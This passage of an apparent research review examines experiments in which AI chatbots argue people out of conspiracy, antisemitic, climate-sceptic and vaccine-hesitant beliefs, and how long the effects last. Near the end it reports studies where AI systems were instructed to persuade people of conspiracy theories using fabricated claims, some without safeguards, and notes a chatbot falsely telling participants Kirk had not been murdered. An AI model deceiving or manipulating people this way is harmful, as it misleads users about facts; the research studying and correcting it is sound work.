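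Participants mostly gave the same explanation as the researchers. The overwhelming majority of those whose belief fell said that tailored facts and logic had persuaded them, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. Those whose belief did not fall complained of thin evidence, but also of bias. However, people are not always good judges of what changed their minds, and it is more flattering to credit the facts than to admit deferring to a computer.

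Neither experiment isolated the effect of tailoring. In every version, including the single message, the AI received the participant's reasons first and wrote for that person. The Just-the-Facts instructions also told it to address the participant's claims in detail. Pennycook told MIT Sloan that evidence matters "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs," but testing that would require a group given equally good evidence about the theory in general. The closest available comparison comes from *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, in which a conversation about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump lowered belief more than a fixed fact sheet did. However, the conversation and the fact sheet also differed in other ways, so the advantage may not have come from tailoring.

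Some indirect evidence fits the view that having the right facts matters more than having many. The Concise version roughly halved the AI's word count, from 1,226 to 588 per conversation, without reducing the effect. Participants in the second experiment who had already heard many counterarguments changed their minds about as much as those who had not, perhaps because the AI told them something new. But people who said the counterarguments they had heard were weak changed less. If believers merely lacked good evidence, one might expect those people to change the most. Some of them may instead dismiss any argument against their theory. The finding is tentative because it comes from one of many tests the researchers ran after seeing the data.

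### When people think the AI is human

People may defer to an AI because they think it is politically neutral, or because admitting a mistake to it is less embarrassing than admitting one to a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether the effect depends on such reactions. They had GPT-4o argue against the beliefs of 955 people over two rounds of conversation. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and independently varied whether the AI wrote in a human-like style. Of the participants, 506 discussed a conspiracy theory and the rest another belief that experts reject.

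Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on average, and neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. A statistical comparison favoured a model without label or style effects by about 500,000 to one. That ratio is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the rejected model also included every combination of label, style and type of belief, and such comparisons penalise a model for each unnecessary term.

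The label would be a poor test if nobody had believed it. Boissin and colleagues never said outright that the expert was human. In participants' closing comments, 45% of the expert group described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and 34% wrote too little to tell. Belief change did not differ significantly between those who thought they had talked to a human and those who suspected an AI. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5%) than the AI group (42.7%), but counting all dropouts' beliefs as unchanged did not alter the result.

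Equal effects in both groups make it unlikely that the conversations work only because people believe a machine is neutral, or only because they can concede to a machine in private. Deference could still play a role, because the label "expert" can encourage it too. Participants in both groups may have given the speaker's claims extra weight, for different reasons.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found a difference when they used humbler human labels. They recruited 876 British and American participants with negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine, and analysed the 554 who remained after dropouts and screening. Some discussed a conspiracy theory with what they knew was an AI, while others believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote every reply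 under the same instructions, and the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make the human labels believable. Compared with an unrelated chat, the conversation lowered belief by 7.9 points under the AI label and 13.8 points under the human labels.

Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to do better. Their result suggests that, for this topic, people changed their minds despite knowing they were talking to an AI. It also suggests that the source matters, since nearly identical arguments had a much larger effect when attributed to a human. Participants rated the supposed humans as more neutral than the AI, and this perception statistically accounted for much of the difference. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so some may have judged the speaker neutral because they found the arguments convincing.

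The gap may be smaller than 5.9 points, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human but made no similar exclusion under the AI label. If those people had changed only as much as the AI-label group, the gap would shrink to about 4 points. Ballot and colleagues think their result differs from Boissin and colleagues' because health matters more to people personally, and because attitudes to chatbots had become more negative by the time of their study. Neither experiment tests these explanations.

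### Theories that are true

Someone who simply defers to an AI should give up a true belief as readily as a false one. The 2024 experiments tested this by accident, because a few of the conspiracies that participants in Study 2 named were real, such as MK Ultra, the Gulf of Tonkin incident and the ECHELON surveillance programme, and the AI had to argue against those too. All figures for this test are the original ones from 2024.

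In their supplement, Costello and colleagues report that the treatment did not lower belief in these true theories. It raised belief by 6.5 points, but the interval ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. Fewer than 20 people, 1.2% of participants, named such theories. The supplement also reports that the effect on true theories differed from the effect on the others by 20.6 points, with an interval from 8 to 33. This interval is much narrower than the first, although a difference between two groups should be at least as uncertain as the result for either group. The two intervals must come from different calculations, and the wider one better reflects the uncertainty in such a small sample.

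Belief fell more where the AI had a better case, as the evidential explanation predicts. GPT-4 Turbo had rated how plausible each theory was. For the theories rated least plausible, which 30.3% of participants named, belief fell by 16.3 points (11.4 to 21.2). For those rated second most plausible, a mixture of true statements and harmless theories that 5.9% named, belief fell by 5.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

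This still does not separate the effect of reasons from deference as clearly as it seems to. GPT-4 Turbo had safeguards and could identify MK Ultra as real, so it may have argued only weakly that it was false, or conceded the point. In that case, even a participant who believed whatever the AI told him would have kept his true belief. Separating the two would require an AI that argued equally hard against true and false theories, and enough participants who believed the true ones.

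The 2024 article contains a second test, on theories the conversation did not cover. Alongside the 15 false theories in the Study 1 questionnaire, participants rated three true ones, about MK Ultra, Operation Northwoods and the tobacco industry. After the treatment, the gap between belief in the true theories and belief in the false ones was 1.5 points wider than in the control group, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .056). Since belief in the false theories fell by almost 5 points relative to the control group, belief in the true ones probably fell by about 3. That estimate is rough, but it suggests that participants became somewhat more suspicious of conspiracy theories in general and only slightly better at telling true from false.

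Costello and colleagues deposited corrected files with new model results for both tests. So few people named true theories that even a small change in who counts as a participant could move the first result considerably, so anyone who cites it should use the corrected files.

### Trust as part of the evidence

Trust in generative AI and trust in institutions were the two personal characteristics that consistently predicted larger effects in 2024. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people to measure the role of trust in AI more precisely. Before the conversation, participants rated their agreement that they trusted technologies like ChatGPT on a scale from 1 to 7. Each extra point on that scale was associated with a 2.1-point larger drop in belief. This implies a drop about 8.5 points larger for someone who agreed (6) than for someone who disagreed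 (2).

If the dialogues worked only through evidence, we would not expect their effect to depend on trust in the AI. The AI had the same instructions whether or not a participant trusted it, and a good argument should be equally good whoever makes it. The finding for institutions is similar. To someone who thinks the government lies about everything, even a detailed government report on the collapse of the towers is weak evidence.

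However, trust and evidence can work together. Participants could rarely check the AI's claims during the conversation, so anyone persuaded by the figures for hot steel had to believe that the AI was reporting the engineers correctly and that the engineers were honest. It is reasonable to give such claims more weight when they come from a trusted source. Participants who trusted AI more may therefore have responded to the same evidence but judged it more reliable.

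Trust was not randomly assigned in these experiments, so people who trust AI may also differ in other ways. Ballot and colleagues did manipulate the source, as did a second experiment. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that presenting an AI as politically biased made people rate it as less persuasive (d = −0.31). Together, these results make it likely that a source's reputation affects how much people change their beliefs. But reputation seems to change the size of the effect rather than cause it, since people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average still lowered their belief by 10.7 points.

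Costello and colleagues also predicted a larger effect in people who are more willing to revise their beliefs in response to evidence, a trait psychologists call actively open-minded thinking. In the first 2024 experiment, the effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard-deviation increase in this trait. The researchers measured the trait about 12 days after the conversation, so being persuaded may have led participants to see themselves as more open-minded. This seems unlikely to explain much, since the treatment and control groups had similar scores.

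None of this shows that people were responding to the truth of the evidence. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants rated the arguments of an AI that promoted conspiracy theories as stronger than those of an AI that argued against them (4.1 versus 3.8 on a five-point scale), and said the promoting AI gave them more new information. The most likely explanation is that people respond to arguments that seem specific and relevant, and give them more weight when they trust the source. An AI can make such arguments with either accurate facts or convincing fabrications.

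### Whether the psychological needs remain

Robbie Sutton, a psychologist whose work with Karen Douglas helped establish the theory that conspiracy beliefs meet psychological needs, objects that the conversations leave those needs in place. He also objects that most participants still believed their theory afterwards, and he is right. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, only 23% of those who began above the midpoint of the belief scale ended below it after the full conversation. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, still above the midpoint.

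In the 2024 article, Costello and colleagues reply that evidence can change such a belief even if needs helped to form it. The AI mostly offered alternative explanations and encouraged critical thinking, and made little attempt to satisfy people's needs. If the stronger versions of the needs theory were right, this approach should have failed. The newer No Facts result supports the reply, since acknowledging the feelings behind a belief had little effect without arguments.

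Incomplete change is also not good evidence that needs in particular sustain these beliefs, because someone who half trusts the AI, or who has three reasons for a belief and hears good answers to two, should also move only part of the way. If a conversation removed a belief but left the need for it, we might expect people to turn to other theories. Instead, belief in theories the conversation had not covered fell slightly.

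Sutton's point about the needs themselves is harder to assess, because these experiments did not measure people's desire for control or certainty before and after the conversation. The closest substitutes come from the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, where Costello and colleagues found an effect of 9.8 points among people who called their theory very important to their worldview, compared with 14.7 among the others. The effect was 7.3 points among the quarter whose friends and family were most likely to share the theory. Neither trend was statistically significant, but both give Sutton's view some support. They fit the idea that needs and loyalties make people somewhat harder to persuade but not immune to evidence.

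## Does the effect carry over to other false beliefs?

The 2024 conversations mostly concerned old theories, such as those about 11 September, which investigators and journalists had been rebutting for years. It is less clear how well an AI would do against a rumour that is a few days old, a theory that draws on prejudice, or a parent's doubts about a vaccine. Researchers have since tested all three. Some worked outside the United States, and some compared the AI with ordinary written information, which is a harder test than comparing it with an unrelated chat about cats and dogs.

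### Theories about events that had just happened

In July 2024, a gunman shot and injured Donald Trump at a campaign rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. The gunman left no manifesto and only a sparse, contradictory trail online, so nobody could explain his motive. Within a week, half the people in a representative US survey had heard the claim that the shooting was staged, and 38% had heard the claim that Democratic operatives planned it. Of everyone surveyed, 11% believed the first claim and 12% believed the second.

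This is a hard case for an AI that persuades by citing evidence. For classic theories, Rand says in New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, "there's a lot of debunking information around," and the model only has to assemble it. A few days after the shooting, there was no official report to cite. But the believers also had little evidence, and they had held their theory for less than two weeks, so it may have been easier to dislodge.

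Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran the first experiment in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* from 16 to 24 July 2024. They recruited 789 US adults and analysed the 472 whose written account of the shooting GPT-4o classified as conspiratorial or possibly so. Half the participants were assigned to at least five rounds of conversation with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was instructed to argue against the theory using evidence. A quarter debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions. The remaining quarter read a fact-checked sheet with 15 pieces of information about the shooting, citing news organisations such as AP and Fox News.

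The researchers repeated this design in September 2025, about a week after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university event in Utah. This time they used Gemini 2.5 Pro, analysed 1,042 believers and preregistered their main analyses. The public knew more about this gunman, who had engraved messages on his bullets and sent others to his partner. Theories still spread about a police cover-up, Israeli involvement and a false-flag operation.

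Compared with the chat about pets, the dialogue lowered belief in the participant's own theory by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting (d = 0.38) and by 7.5 points after Kirk's death (d = 0.37). It lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the fact sheet did in the first experiment (95% interval 1.5 to 9.7) and by 6.5 points more in the second (3.4 to 9.5). By subtraction, the fact sheet lowered belief by only about 1 point more than the chat about pets did. This explains the claim, which New Atlas attributes to Cornell University, that the chatbot was roughly five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. The ratio matches the data, but one more point of effect from the fact sheet would have roughly halved it.

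More people dropped out of the dialogue than out of the alternatives. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left the dialogue, three left the unrelated chat and none left the fact sheet. The researchers counted the dropouts' beliefs as unchanged. Under harsher assumptions, the dialogue's advantage over the fact sheet could have been zero in the Trump experiment, but it remained in the Kirk experiment.

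Participants also answered fixed questions about whether there was a cover-up and whether hidden factors lay behind the event. Their ratings fell by 7.0 to 7.6 points relative to the unrelated chat, so the result does not depend on the AI's summary of each person's theory. Trust in the official explanation rose by 5.1 points in the Kirk experiment but did not rise significantly in the Trump experiment, perhaps because there was little official explanation to trust.

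An effect of about 7 points is a little over half the 12.3 points (the original figure) in the second 2024 experiment. Part of the gap may come from looser screening, since the newer experiments kept people whose accounts were only possibly conspiratorial. In the Trump experiment, that group's ratings averaged 48.5, just under the midpoint that the 2024 studies required.

The AI also argued differently when it had less evidence to draw on. Costello, Rabb and colleagues had a language model label the persuasive strategy in each of the AI's sentences. In the Trump conversations, the share of sentences that argued from facts and logic was 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about classic theories. Gemini more often stressed how little anyone knew yet, recommended credible sources and asked participants what would change their minds. In the Kirk conversations, the AI's mix of strategies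 was close to the usual one, although it talked more about the harm conspiracy theories do. Belief dropped by nearly the same amount in both experiments, which suggests that an AI doesn't need much counter-evidence if it can show that a theory has little support. This is still reasoning about evidence, which the No Facts instructions had forbidden. However, the two experiments differed in event, model and year, and neither randomly assigned the AI's strategies.

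The AI is also more likely to make errors about recent events. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, seven of them with people who qualified as believers, it wrongly told participants that Kirk had not been murdered. These conversations do not count as truthful persuasion, even though the AI was arguing against a conspiracy theory, but excluding them did not substantively change the immediate results.

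### Whether one conversation protects against the next theory

In September 2024, a second gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors charged him with attempted assassination. The researchers surveyed 270 of the original believers about this event. Those who had argued with the AI two months earlier had about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth (odds ratio 0.52, interval 0.31 to 0.84). The result was similar for the belief that the truth would stay hidden from most people.

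The abstract of an earlier version of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes treated participants as "half as likely" to believe conspiracies about the second attempt. That overstates the result, because halving the odds of a common belief reduces its probability by less than half. For example, if 60% of the comparison group held the belief, halving the odds would lower that share to about 43%, making treated participants roughly 70% as likely to hold it.

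The second follow-up was larger, and the researchers had registered their plan for it. A few weeks after Kirk's death, an attacker shot people and set a fire at a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan. Among the 872 believers who returned, those who had argued with the AI rated conspiracy theories about this attack only 0.5 points lower than the others did (interval from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 points higher). They rated other popular conspiracy theories 3.3 points lower, but the difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned. Fewer participants were drawn to theories about the church attack to begin with, so there was less belief to prevent. Even so, this better-planned test did not show the protection against new theories that the first follow-up seemed to show.

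### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Some conspiracy theories about Jews are centuries old. If prejudice sustains them, believers might keep them even after losing an argument about the facts. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, including Costello, Pennycook and Rand, tested this in January 2025 in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. The report appeared on the website of the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism.

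The researchers asked 2,432 US adults to rate six such theories, for example that rich Jewish families manipulate world events or that historians have exaggerated the Holocaust. Half of them (1,224 people) rated at least one theory above the midpoint and went on to the experiment. One group argued with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had told to make the strongest case it could and to focus on facts rather than scolding. A second group talked to Claude about working from home. A third group had the same chat about working from home, then read a warning that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous.

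The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat did (interval 10.5 to 15.7, d = 0.64), which is within the range of the original 2024 effects. It lowered belief by 9.3 points more than the warning did (6.4 to 12.1), so the warning alone lowered belief by about 4 points. The warning made clear which answer the researchers would prefer but gave people no reason to change their minds. A demand effect could therefore explain perhaps 30% of the drop, close to the limit from the No Facts experiment.

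Claude's effect was smaller among the quarter of participants who believed the six theories most strongly and among those with the least favourable view of Jews. Political party made no significant difference.

The researchers also measured whether people who gave up some of their belief came to see Jews more favourably, using ratings from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Across the whole sample, the dialogue raised this rating by 1 point relative to the unrelated chat, which was not statistically significant. Among the 266 people who began below 50, it raised the rating by 7.3 points (3.5 to 11.2), and by 6.1 points relative to the warning. The researchers had planned to test whether the effect depended on initial attitudes, so this result is more credible than one found by searching the data for subgroups, but it rests on fewer than 100 people per group on average. If the result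 holds up, it suggests that false beliefs about Jews help cause prejudice rather than merely expressing it.

### Climate change

Two research teams have held similar conversations about climate change, with different results. Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, asked people for their main reservation about it. According to an earlier version of the paper, 1,947 people gave one. The most common were that climate change has natural causes (15%), that the problem is overwhelming (10%) and that climate policies would harm the economy (8%). Only the first is plainly a false belief, so the experiment tested more than debunking.

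The conversation substantially reduced people's conviction in their own reservation, whereas a written statement of the scientific consensus, the usual approach, did not. The conversation also increased people's willingness to make sacrifices and their donations to a climate charity more than the statement did, although both had only small effects on general attitudes to climate change. Republicans' reservations weakened substantially, but less than those of Democrats and independents.

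A separate team in Australia had less success with climate sceptics. In *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism*, Hornsey and colleagues had 949 sceptics talk with ChatGPT in the first experiment and 333 in the second. The sceptics became slightly less confident in their initial view and slightly more willing to act. Their general scepticism fell modestly, and only in the second experiment. Doubling the conversation from three rounds to six brought no further benefit, which fits the earlier finding that a single tailored message has most of the effect of a full conversation.

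These results may be less contradictory than they look. Both teams weakened the particular objection people had raised, and both found little change in broader attitudes. Czarnek and colleagues also included people who accepted climate change but felt overwhelmed by it. These people were probably easier to persuade than committed sceptics.

### Vaccination

Ordinary public-health material has done better compared with chatbots than the fact sheets in the conspiracy experiments. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and other cancers, or who were unsure whether they had been. About a week before the experiment, the parents rated their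 likelihood of having the child vaccinated within a year at an average of 27 out of 100.

One group then talked for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which was given the reason each parent had rated most important for not vaccinating. A second group talked with a version that kept its messages to three sentences. A third spent at least three minutes reading their own government's leaflet about the vaccine, and a fourth received nothing. Compared with receiving nothing, the leaflet raised intentions most (d = 0.53), followed by the standard chatbot (0.48) and the brief one (0.33). The researchers calculated d from the spread left after adjusting for parents' starting intentions. Changes in intentions had a standard deviation of 25 points, so these effects are roughly 13, 12 and 8 points.

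The leaflet did at least as well as the standard chatbot, but their intervals overlap almost completely, so it was not clearly better. None of the treatments led more parents to report that their child had been vaccinated. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that a visit to the doctor takes planning, which persuasion does not provide, and that 45 days may have been too short to see a difference.

They contrast their trial with one in the United States, in which a GPT-4 chatbot did beat a government brochure on the same vaccine. Parents in that trial spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, which may partly explain its advantage. The researchers also measured intentions in a single session.

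Trials in Asia have also had mixed results. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, ran a trial in Chinese middle schools that gave parents access to an AI chatbot for two weeks. These parents were substantially more likely to book or obtain the HPV vaccine than parents who received nothing. The trial is the best evidence that such a chatbot can change behaviour, although it did not compare the chatbot with a leaflet.

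Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, gave 91 adults in Hong Kong who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines a five-week course with a chatbot, and sent links to government web pages to another 86. Hesitancy, the main outcome, did not differ significantly between the groups. The chatbot group reported being readier for vaccination (d = 0.52) and trusting the government more (d = 0.54), but the researchers state that they removed the "30% top outliers" from their analysis, an unusually large share, so these gains need confirming.

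Trials from before ChatGPT show that a conversational format alone is not enough to persuade people. *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* reports on 2,045 people in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore in 2022. Among guardians of children in Hong Kong, 26% of chatbot users became less willing to accept vaccination, compared with 12% of those without the chatbot.

### Where the effect is large and where it is small

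The table gives the immediate effect of each dialogue. Ballot and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 vaccine conspiracy theories, described earlier, is included for comparison.

| Topic and study | Sample and model | Advantage over an unrelated chat or no treatment | Advantage over written information or a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump shooting, Costello, Rabb and colleagues | 472 believers, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.0 points | 5.6 points over a fact sheet |
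| Kirk killing, Costello, Rabb and colleagues | 1,042 believers, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 points | 6.5 points over a fact sheet |
| Antisemitic theories, Rabb and colleagues | 1,224 believers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.1 points | 9.3 points over a warning |
| COVID-19 vaccine theories, Ballot and colleagues | 554 people, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.9 points labelled as AI, 13.8 labelled as human | Not tested |
| Climate reservations, Czarnek and colleagues | 1,947 people, ChatGPT | Substantial | Clear advantage over a consensus statement |
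| HPV vaccination intentions, Sehgal and colleagues | 1,297 parents, GPT-4o | About 12 points (standard) and 8 (brief) | None over a government leaflet |

The dialogues worked much better than written information in some experiments and no better in others. The difference may depend on whether one document can answer most people's reasons. In the antisemitism experiment, 112 people discussed the theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians, and 60% of the distinct claims they made to support it were each made by only one person, so no leaflet could have anticipated them all. Parents' reasons for not vaccinating came mostly from a standard list of 13, and a well-written leaflet can address many of those. This is a conjecture, since no experiment has compared topics where people have similar reasons with topics where they don't.

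The dialogues also change belief in the claim under discussion more than they change related beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Average warmth towards Jews hardly rose, general climate attitudes moved little, and intentions to vaccinate did not lead to vaccinations in Sehgal and colleagues' trial. Similarly, according to the review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), Karakaş and Jaeger found that a conversation with an AI weakened the beliefs that eating meat is necessary and natural but left another belief about it unchanged.

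People who start with a stronger belief have more room to lower it. Believers in the antisemitism experiment started at about 82 points on average, while conspiracy ratings in the two unfolding-event experiments averaged around 64. In the Kirk experiment, the effect grew by about 1.6 points for every 10 points of starting belief. If that held across studies, the difference in starting belief would explain about 3 of the 6 points that separate the antisemitism result from the others. This is only a rough estimate, because the Trump experiment did not show the same pattern.

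The effect may also depend on who runs the study. At least one of Costello, Pennycook and Rand helped run most of the experiments that found large effects on conspiracy beliefs, including Boissin and colleagues' study. Hornsey and colleagues, working independently, found small effects, and Sehgal and colleagues found no advantage over a leaflet. But both teams also chose different topics, so their results do not show that the original effect shrinks when other researchers test it. Ballot and colleagues, who recruited British as well as American participants, found effects on conspiracy beliefs close to the usual range, and Nyhan has reported reproducing the 2024 results. A full independent repeat of the original procedure outside the United States, on the same kinds of theory, would separate the effect of the team from that of the topic.

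## How long does the change last, and can it be undone?

Most of the ratings in these experiments were taken minutes after people finished talking to the AI. If belief recovered over the following week, the dialogues would have little practical value, however large the initial drop. Researchers have therefore followed up weeks or months later with some of the people whom an AI argued out of a conspiracy theory or steered towards a political candidate. For people whom an AI talked into a conspiracy theory, there is only same-day evidence, because the researchers corrected the false claims before letting anyone leave.

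### Calculating persistence

Persistence is the difference between the treatment and control groups at follow-up, divided by the difference straight after the conversation. This ratio is unreliable when the initial difference is small. Suppose each difference could be off by 1 point in either direction. If an effect shrinks from 16 points to 8, persistence is between 41% and 60%, but if it shrinks from 4 points to 2, persistence could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

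Dropout can distort the result further. Imagine that an AI lowers belief by 20 points in 50 of 100 people and has no effect on the other 50, for an average drop of 10 points. If 25 of the unmoved people skip the follow-up survey, the average drop among those who answer is 13.3 points. Persistence then appears to be 133%, although nobody's belief has changed since the conversation.

Changes in the control group matter because the 2024 study admitted only people who rated their theory above the midpoint. Some of them will have rated it higher than they usually would, so their later ratings will tend to be lower even without treatment (regression to the mean). If this lowers both groups by 4 points over two months, while the treatment group also regains 4 points of belief as the effect of the AI's arguments fades, the treatment group's average will not move, and someone looking only at that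 group would wrongly conclude that the effect had not faded.

Asking the same question repeatedly may also preserve an effect. Participants in the 2024 study could rate the same sentence up to four times. Some may have remembered their last answer and wanted to be consistent, and the first follow-up may have reminded them of the conversation before the second. Researchers could measure this by leaving a random group out of the first follow-up, but the 2024 study didn't.

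Estimates of persistence are also misleading if researchers choose whom to follow up based on people's first responses. If they contact only people whose ratings fell by at least 20 points, some of those people will have given an unusually low rating that day by chance. Their next ratings will be higher even if the AI's effect has not faded, so persistence will look too low. Persistence will look too high if researchers measure the first effect in everyone but the later effect only in people the AI persuaded.

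### The 2024 study after ten days and two months

Costello and colleagues contacted Study 1 participants again after 10 days, when 631 replied, and after two months, when 529 did. Study 2 had no follow-up, so the evidence on durability comes from the experiment with the larger immediate effect. All figures below are the original ones from 2024.

Belief in the focal theory hardly changed in the two months after the conversation. In the treatment group, the rating at two months differed by 0.03 points from the rating straight after the conversation (95% interval −2.24 to 2.31). The change after 10 days was also less than a point and not statistically significant. The article gives it as 0.63 points with an interval from −2.72 to 1.46, but that interval is centred on −0.63, so one of the signs is probably a misprint.

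The confidence interval at two months allows the treatment group to have regained at most about 2.3 points of belief, or 14% of the 16.8-point effect. But this compares the treatment group with its own earlier ratings, so regression to the mean could be hiding some decay. Costello and colleagues say they also compared the treatment and control groups at each date to allow for this.

The study also compared the treatment and control groups on other theories, using those of the 15 in the questionnaire that each participant had believed at the start and had not discussed with the AI. Straight after the conversation, belief in these theories had fallen by 6.1 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. Two months later the difference was 5.3 points (2.3 to 8.4), so about 88% of the effect remained, although the interval is wide. Across all the theories that participants had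 not discussed, including those they had never believed, the treatment group's average belief was 3.05 points below its starting level straight after the conversation and 2.46 points below it after two months.

Dropout is a more serious concern, because about 16% of participants missed the first follow-up and 32% missed the second. These rates were almost the same in the treatment and control groups. Within the treatment group, people who returned had started with about the same belief in their theory as those who did not. But people whom the AI had persuaded may have been more willing to return, and comparing starting beliefs can't rule that out. A better test would compare how much beliefs changed during the conversation among those who returned and those who did not.

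Costello and colleagues instead ran the severe check mentioned earlier, which assumes that everyone who missed the follow-up went back to their first rating. The effect was still 12.7 points (9.5 to 15.9), about three-quarters of the original 16.8. They describe the check as covering "the 14% of participants who did not complete the follow-up", which is close to the dropout at 10 days but less than half the dropout at two months. The 12.7 points is therefore probably not a two-month result.

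By a rough calculation, about 11.4 points would remain after two months if the 68% who returned had kept the full effect and everyone else had lost all of it. The true figure is probably higher, since it is unlikely that every missing person reverted completely. Even the pessimistic estimate of 11.4 points is larger than the immediate effects of about 7 points in the experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings.

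The September 2026 correction does not yet establish exactly how persistent the effect is. The description of the corrected archive repeats that the effect remained two months later and adds that the new analysis keeps the original restrictions on follow-up data, but it gives no new persistence figures. Phelan's summary of the researchers' general assurance about the corrected results does not specifically mention the follow-ups.

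The methods section of the 2024 article counts 529 people at the two-month follow-up, but a flow chart in its supplement counts 565, even though the chart includes only people who had also answered at 10 days. A difference of 36 people is unlikely to make a lasting effect look temporary, but it could shift the estimate by a point or so. The corrected public files contain each person's ratings before the conversation, after it and at both follow-ups, so anyone can recalculate how much of the effect lasted, compared with the control group, and check whether the people who came back were those whose beliefs the AI had changed most.

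Retraction Watch mentions that Brendan Nyhan repeated the study twice but does not say whether he asked people again later. If he did, his results would be a valuable check on how long the change lasts.

### Political views fade faster

Political conversations have had less durable effects. In experiments published in 2025, chatbots talked with thousands of people and argued for candidates or positions. Rand, a senior author of the studies, told the news agency AFP that around half of the persuasive effect remained after one month in Britain and a third in the United States. He called any effect that lasts a month "comparatively rare" in social science.

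| Outcome | Time since the conversation | Share of the first effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the focal theory, treatment group only (2024, original) | 2 months | No significant loss; the interval allows a loss of up to 14% |
| Belief in the focal theory, counting all dropouts as reverted (2024, original) | Probably 10 days | About 76% |
| Belief in other theories the person had held, against control (2024, original) | 2 months | About 88% |
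| Political views in Britain, according to Rand | 1 month | About half |
| Political views in the United States, according to Rand | 1 month | About a third |

The contrast is larger in points. The American chatbots shifted Trump supporters towards Kamala Harris by almost 4 points on a 100-point scale, so if a third of that remained, the lasting change was a little over 1 point. Rand gave a journalist rounded figures, and a share calculated from such a small effect is likely to be imprecise, so the gap between Britain and the United States may not mean much. The gap between either country's result and the conspiracy study's is harder to attribute to chance.

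The effect of an ordinary fact-check has usually shrunk when researchers question people again, though they can sometimes still detect it after more than two weeks. The fact sheet in the Trump shooting experiment is not a useful comparison for durability, because it lowered belief by only about a point to begin with. Still, an effect that survives two months almost intact would be unusual for a correction as well as for political persuasion.

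Costello and colleagues attribute the durability of their 2024 result to how participants processed the arguments. Psychologists distinguish a "central route" to persuasion, in which people weigh arguments carefully, from a "peripheral route", in which they respond to superficial cues such as a speaker's group or an emotional appeal. Beliefs changed by the central route tend to stay changed longer. The conspiracy dialogues fit this route because the AI relied mainly on evidence and encouraged critical thinking.

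But the same explanation should apply to the political chatbots. According to AFP's report, their most common tactic was to be polite and provide evidence, and chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive. If people weighed evidence in both kinds of conversation, that can't fully explain why one effect lasted and the other faded.

The subject matter probably accounts for part of the difference. A conspiracy theory usually makes a claim about a past event, such as how the World Trade Center towers fell, and it may depend on a few pieces of evidence. Someone who learns that steel weakens long before it melts has lost a reason to believe the theory, and little in the next month's news will restore it. An opinion of a candidate depends on information that keeps arriving during the campaign. A Trump supporter whom a chatbot has moved towards Harris will go on seeing advertisements,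 news and friends' comments that push the other way, so the chatbot's facts become a few considerations among many.

As described earlier, accurate information about US elections durably raised Republicans' confidence that the 2020 and 2024 votes were free of widespread fraud. Election fraud is as partisan a subject as support for a candidate, which suggests that effects don't fade just because the subject is political. They may last longer when people are judging what happened than when they are deciding whom to support.

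No experiment has properly tested this explanation. The political and conspiracy experiments also differed in their questions, participants and dates, and the conspiracy study asked each person about a sentence based on their own words, which may have been easier to remember. A fair comparison would put the same people through both kinds of conversation and ask about each after the same interval. Belief in a conspiracy theory might also recover as new rumours appear, which is more likely with a recent shooting than with the moon landings.

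### Correcting people straight after a deceptive conversation

It is easier to test whether an AI can undo a false belief that another AI has just created. In their 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues told AI systems to argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about, which raised belief by about 12 to 14 points in the first two studies. Everyone in these "bunking" groups then went through a two-stage correction before leaving the study.

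Participants first read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and had to confirm that they understood they had probably seen false claims. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and the first AI's instructions. Its task was to identify and rebut each false claim. Afterwards, participants rated the theory a third time.

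The correction lowered belief by 19.2 points in Study 1, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, and by 15.4 points in Study 2, which used the ordinary version. Both groups ended below their starting point, by 5.8 points in Study 1 and 3.2 in Study 2.

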